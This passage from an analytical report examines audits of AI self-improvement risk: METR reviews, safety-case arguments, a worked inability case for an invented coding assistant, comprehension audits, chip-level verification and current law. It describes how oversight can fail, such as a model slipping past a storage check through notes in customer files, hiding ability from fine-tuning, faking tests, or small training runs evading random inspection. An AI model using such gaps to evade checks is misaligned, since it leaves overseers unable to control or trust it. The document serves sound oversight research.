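After reading some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring and would have had no way of knowing it.

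METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment results (METR, 2026). In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out how AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

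The October review is less reassuring about self-improvement than its conclusion might suggest, because Jurkovic and colleagues were judging the risk of a catastrophe. A model far too weak to cause one can still add several points to its successor's score. METR thought it plausible that the same models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for research automation. An argument from limited capability also stops holding as models improve. At the pace METR measured in November, time horizons grow by a factor of about two and a half between mid-July and early December.

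A review of one model at one date also misses what a company's systems can do together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In June, METR (2026) argued for repeating such company-wide assessments periodically. These assessments suit self-improvement better than single-model reviews because they also cover models that a company never releases. In July, for instance, Anthropic's most capable model was for internal use only.

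### Safety cases and the inability argument

Anthropic's chain of claims resembles a safety case. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. They describe four kinds of argument:

| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting |
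| Control | The system might be able to, but measures such as monitoring would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | The system could get past those measures but would not try |
| Deference | AI advisers that have proved credible judge the system to be safe |

A developer starts by defining the system, its setting, and the outcomes that the case must rule out. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, breaks the system into parts, and assesses the risk from each part and then from the parts working together. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a regulator also consider a "risk case", which argues the opposite side. They expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve, after which developers will need one of the other kinds of argument.

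A claim that a system cannot improve itself needs an inability argument. A trustworthiness argument can't replace it, because a system can be unwilling to improve itself and still be able to. Control measures can contribute only by enforcing limits on what the system can access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders should spend their time verifying safety cases yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, thinking of hypotheses, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Publishing the evidence would let rival companies copy the practices that work and let readers judge how competent the investigators are.

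The objection is weaker for an inability claim that states its budget, tasks and largest tolerated gain, since an auditor can refute it by measuring a single gain above that limit. Confirming the claim is harder because the methods are unsettled, especially those for estimating how much ability a test might have failed to bring out. A researcher in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite warned of a drawback to precision: the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion.

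### A worked inability argument

Suppose a company sells Mender, an invented coding assistant built on a small model, which repairs faults in customers' programs. The company wants to certify this claim:

*In the company's service, with its current scaffold and tools, Mender cannot raise its own expected score or a successor's by more than 2 percentage points on a set of 500 held-out repair tasks within 90 days.*

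The company accepts at most a 5% chance that the claim is false. Mender would need both somewhere to store a lasting change and the skill to make a useful one to break the limit, and according to the safety case it has neither.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Mender's weights are fixed, and no successor learns from its work | Matching hashes on every machine; a complete list of training data; a technical block on using Mender for training code | An engineer trains the next model on Mender's best repairs |
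| Mender has no lasting writable state | The service runs each job in a fresh copy and then deletes it; inspectors plant a marked file and confirm that the next job can't find it | Information survives somewhere outside the service |
| Mender has little research skill, with a margin | It scores 3% on a research test after fine-tuning, while the weakest older model that gained more than 2 points in any improvement loop scores 12% | Mender hid its ability even from fine-tuning, or someone finds a route that takes less skill |
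| The company retests after any change | The certificate names the hashes of the weights and the scaffold, and lapses when either changes or after 90 days | Something else changes, such as the tools Mender can call |

The margin in the third row allows for the possibility that better elicitation would raise Mender's score. If a new scaffold doubled the score to 6%, it would still be half that of the weakest model known to have broken the limit. The controls on weights and storage need a similar margin over Mender's hacking skills.

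The weakest claim is the one about lasting state. Mender's job is to write files that remain in customers' projects, and a coding agent reads a project's files before it starts work. Mender could leave a note on how to run the project's tests, read it the next time it works there, and do better. The inspectors' marked file would not reveal this, because the note is stored with the customer. The 500 tasks would not reveal it either if they all come from projects where Mender has never worked.

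The claim about skill gives little protection here, because writing a useful note is much easier than doing machine-learning research. Suppose reviewers judge that the claim about weights has a 2% chance of being false, the claim about storage 15% and the claim about skill 20%. If these failures are independent, the chance that a change can last and that Mender has the skill to exploit it is

(1 − 0.98 × 0.85) × 0.20 = 3.3%,

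which is within the 5% that the company accepts. If Mender certainly has the skill to write notes, however, any failure of the storage claim breaks the limit, and the chance becomes

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 15.3%.

The company can repair the argument by measuring the route it overlooked. It would add tasks from familiar projects to the test, encourage Mender to leave itself notes over 90 days of work, and compare its scores with and without the notes. If the largest plausible gain is below 2 points, the certificate can remain valid. Otherwise, the company would have to stop Mender from reading its notes, making the product less useful, or make a weaker claim.

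An auditor hired to write the risk case would look for this kind of gap. The company's own engineers might miss it because they think of the customer's files as the product, not as memory.

### Auditing what people understand

Companies that want AI to work on their next models can't make Mender's claim. They can say at most that people approve the results. Bodkin and colleagues argue that this approval is meaningless if the approvers don't understand the work.

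There is reason to worry that people may not understand the AI work they supervise. Anthropic reportedly said that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. The person can approve it without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An experiment by Shen and Tamkin found that developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and did not save much time on average.

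The remedy that Bodkin and colleagues propose, a comprehension audit, examines people instead of code:

1. Outside experts join the company for an extended period and learn how its systems and research methods work.
2. They follow code changes, experiments, the allocation of chips and upcoming releases.
3. They choose a contribution to audit, such as a new training recipe or the conclusion of an experiment. They pick some at random and others because they are important or show signs of weak human review.
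4. They study it without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
5. In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions.
6. The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The contributors can appeal.

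The auditors check whether the contributors understood the work when they approved it. No one has to know everything, but for each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to answer questions. The contributors must understand the design, the code and the research process thoroughly, and know the results well. They don't have to explain what happens inside the model, since nobody in the field can do that well.

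After a failure, the company must pause development of that contribution and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team closes the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. If the contributors don't turn up in time, the same restrictions apply until they do. Bodkin and colleagues don't want individuals disciplined, because people who fear punishment might hide what they don't know.

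The audits target a gradual, general loss of understanding. They could also expose particular faults that slip past inattentive reviewers, such as incomplete work, faked tests and misread requirements. The more contributions would fail, the fewer random audits it takes to catch one:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of catching one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
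| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen random audits every three months are enough to notice if nobody can understand 25% of the work, but they are unlikely to find a single rare change. If one contribution in 1,000 lets a system improve itself, 17 audits have a 1.7% chance of picking it.

The audits seem to take little time by a large company's standards. If four contributors attend each meeting and two auditors each spend a week preparing, 17 audits take about 100 hours of the contributors' time and about 1,400 hours of the auditors'. Delays are a bigger problem, because one failed audit can hold up a whole release. Qualified auditors are also scarce, since they must know as much as the experts they question.

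Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published safety regime for leading AI companies that makes human understanding a condition for continuing work. Their data bear on whether such a condition is needed. In leading open-source AI projects, code output rose while human review comments per line fell, and the rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, because a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it.

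A pass would make the claim of human approval more credible, but it would not change the system's ability to improve itself. A team could fully understand a training method that Claude invented, approve it and get a much better successor. The exemption for model internals also matters, because people may understand every line of a training program without being able to predict what the trained model will do.

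### Checking claims between rivals

Embedded auditors can work only where the organization being audited lets them in. Governments or companies that distrust each other need evidence that is hard for the other side to fake and doesn't reveal that side's secrets.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes such a method for large training runs:

1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally records a hash of the weights in the chip's memory.
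2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each one.
4. The inspectors rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training to check that the transcript is genuine, using computers that both sides trust.

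Governments would also track sales of AI chips so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the inspectors can match the records without taking a copy of the model from the developer.

Random inspection works well for runs that use many chips. If a company with 100,000 chips runs a forbidden job on 1,000 of them, inspecting 300 random chips gives a 95% chance of including at least one that ran the job. If the job uses only 10 chips, inspectors need to check about 26,000 for the same chance. Training on a single chip, as in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, would almost certainly go undetected.

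*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a subtler lie, in which the training run is real but the developer misreports the data. A model tends to do slightly better on examples it has just trained on. Inspectors can test saved versions of the weights for this effect, and if it is missing for the reported data, that suggests the developer used other data. Rerunning parts of the training is less likely to catch small additions. If a developer hides 2,400 examples in one of 1,000 stretches of training and inspectors rerun 20, they have a 2% chance of rerunning the right one. Claude Sonnet 5's best training set for Opus 4.8 had about 2,400 examples.

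*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification. They rely on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Using several at once makes cheating harder, because even if a developer falsifies the transcript of a run, an engineer who knows about the run could still report it. Baker and colleagues caution that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

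All these methods verify conduct. They could show that a country kept to an agreement not to train successors above a certain size, but not that its models lack the skill to help train one. They also miss changes to scaffolds and skill libraries.

### What the law requires

No law in force in California or the European Union requires a developer to show that its systems cannot improve themselves. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest because it covers models used only internally. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

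The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that doubles the pace of a company's research doesn't meet that definition by itself. Developers write their own frameworks, and they must disclose how far they use outside evaluators but don't have to use any. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployments. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

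Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists loss of control as a risk that signatories must assess, and includes self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the capabilities to consider. Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. But the Act's duties apply to models on the European market, so a model that a company keeps for its own research may not be covered.

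According to Anthropic, American companies also voluntarily pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Companies can dismiss auditors they invite, but they could not dismiss these evaluators. With that legal standing, the evaluators could demand the training records and unpublished results on which an inability claim depends. The draft had one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months, long enough for time horizons to grow 32-fold at the current pace.
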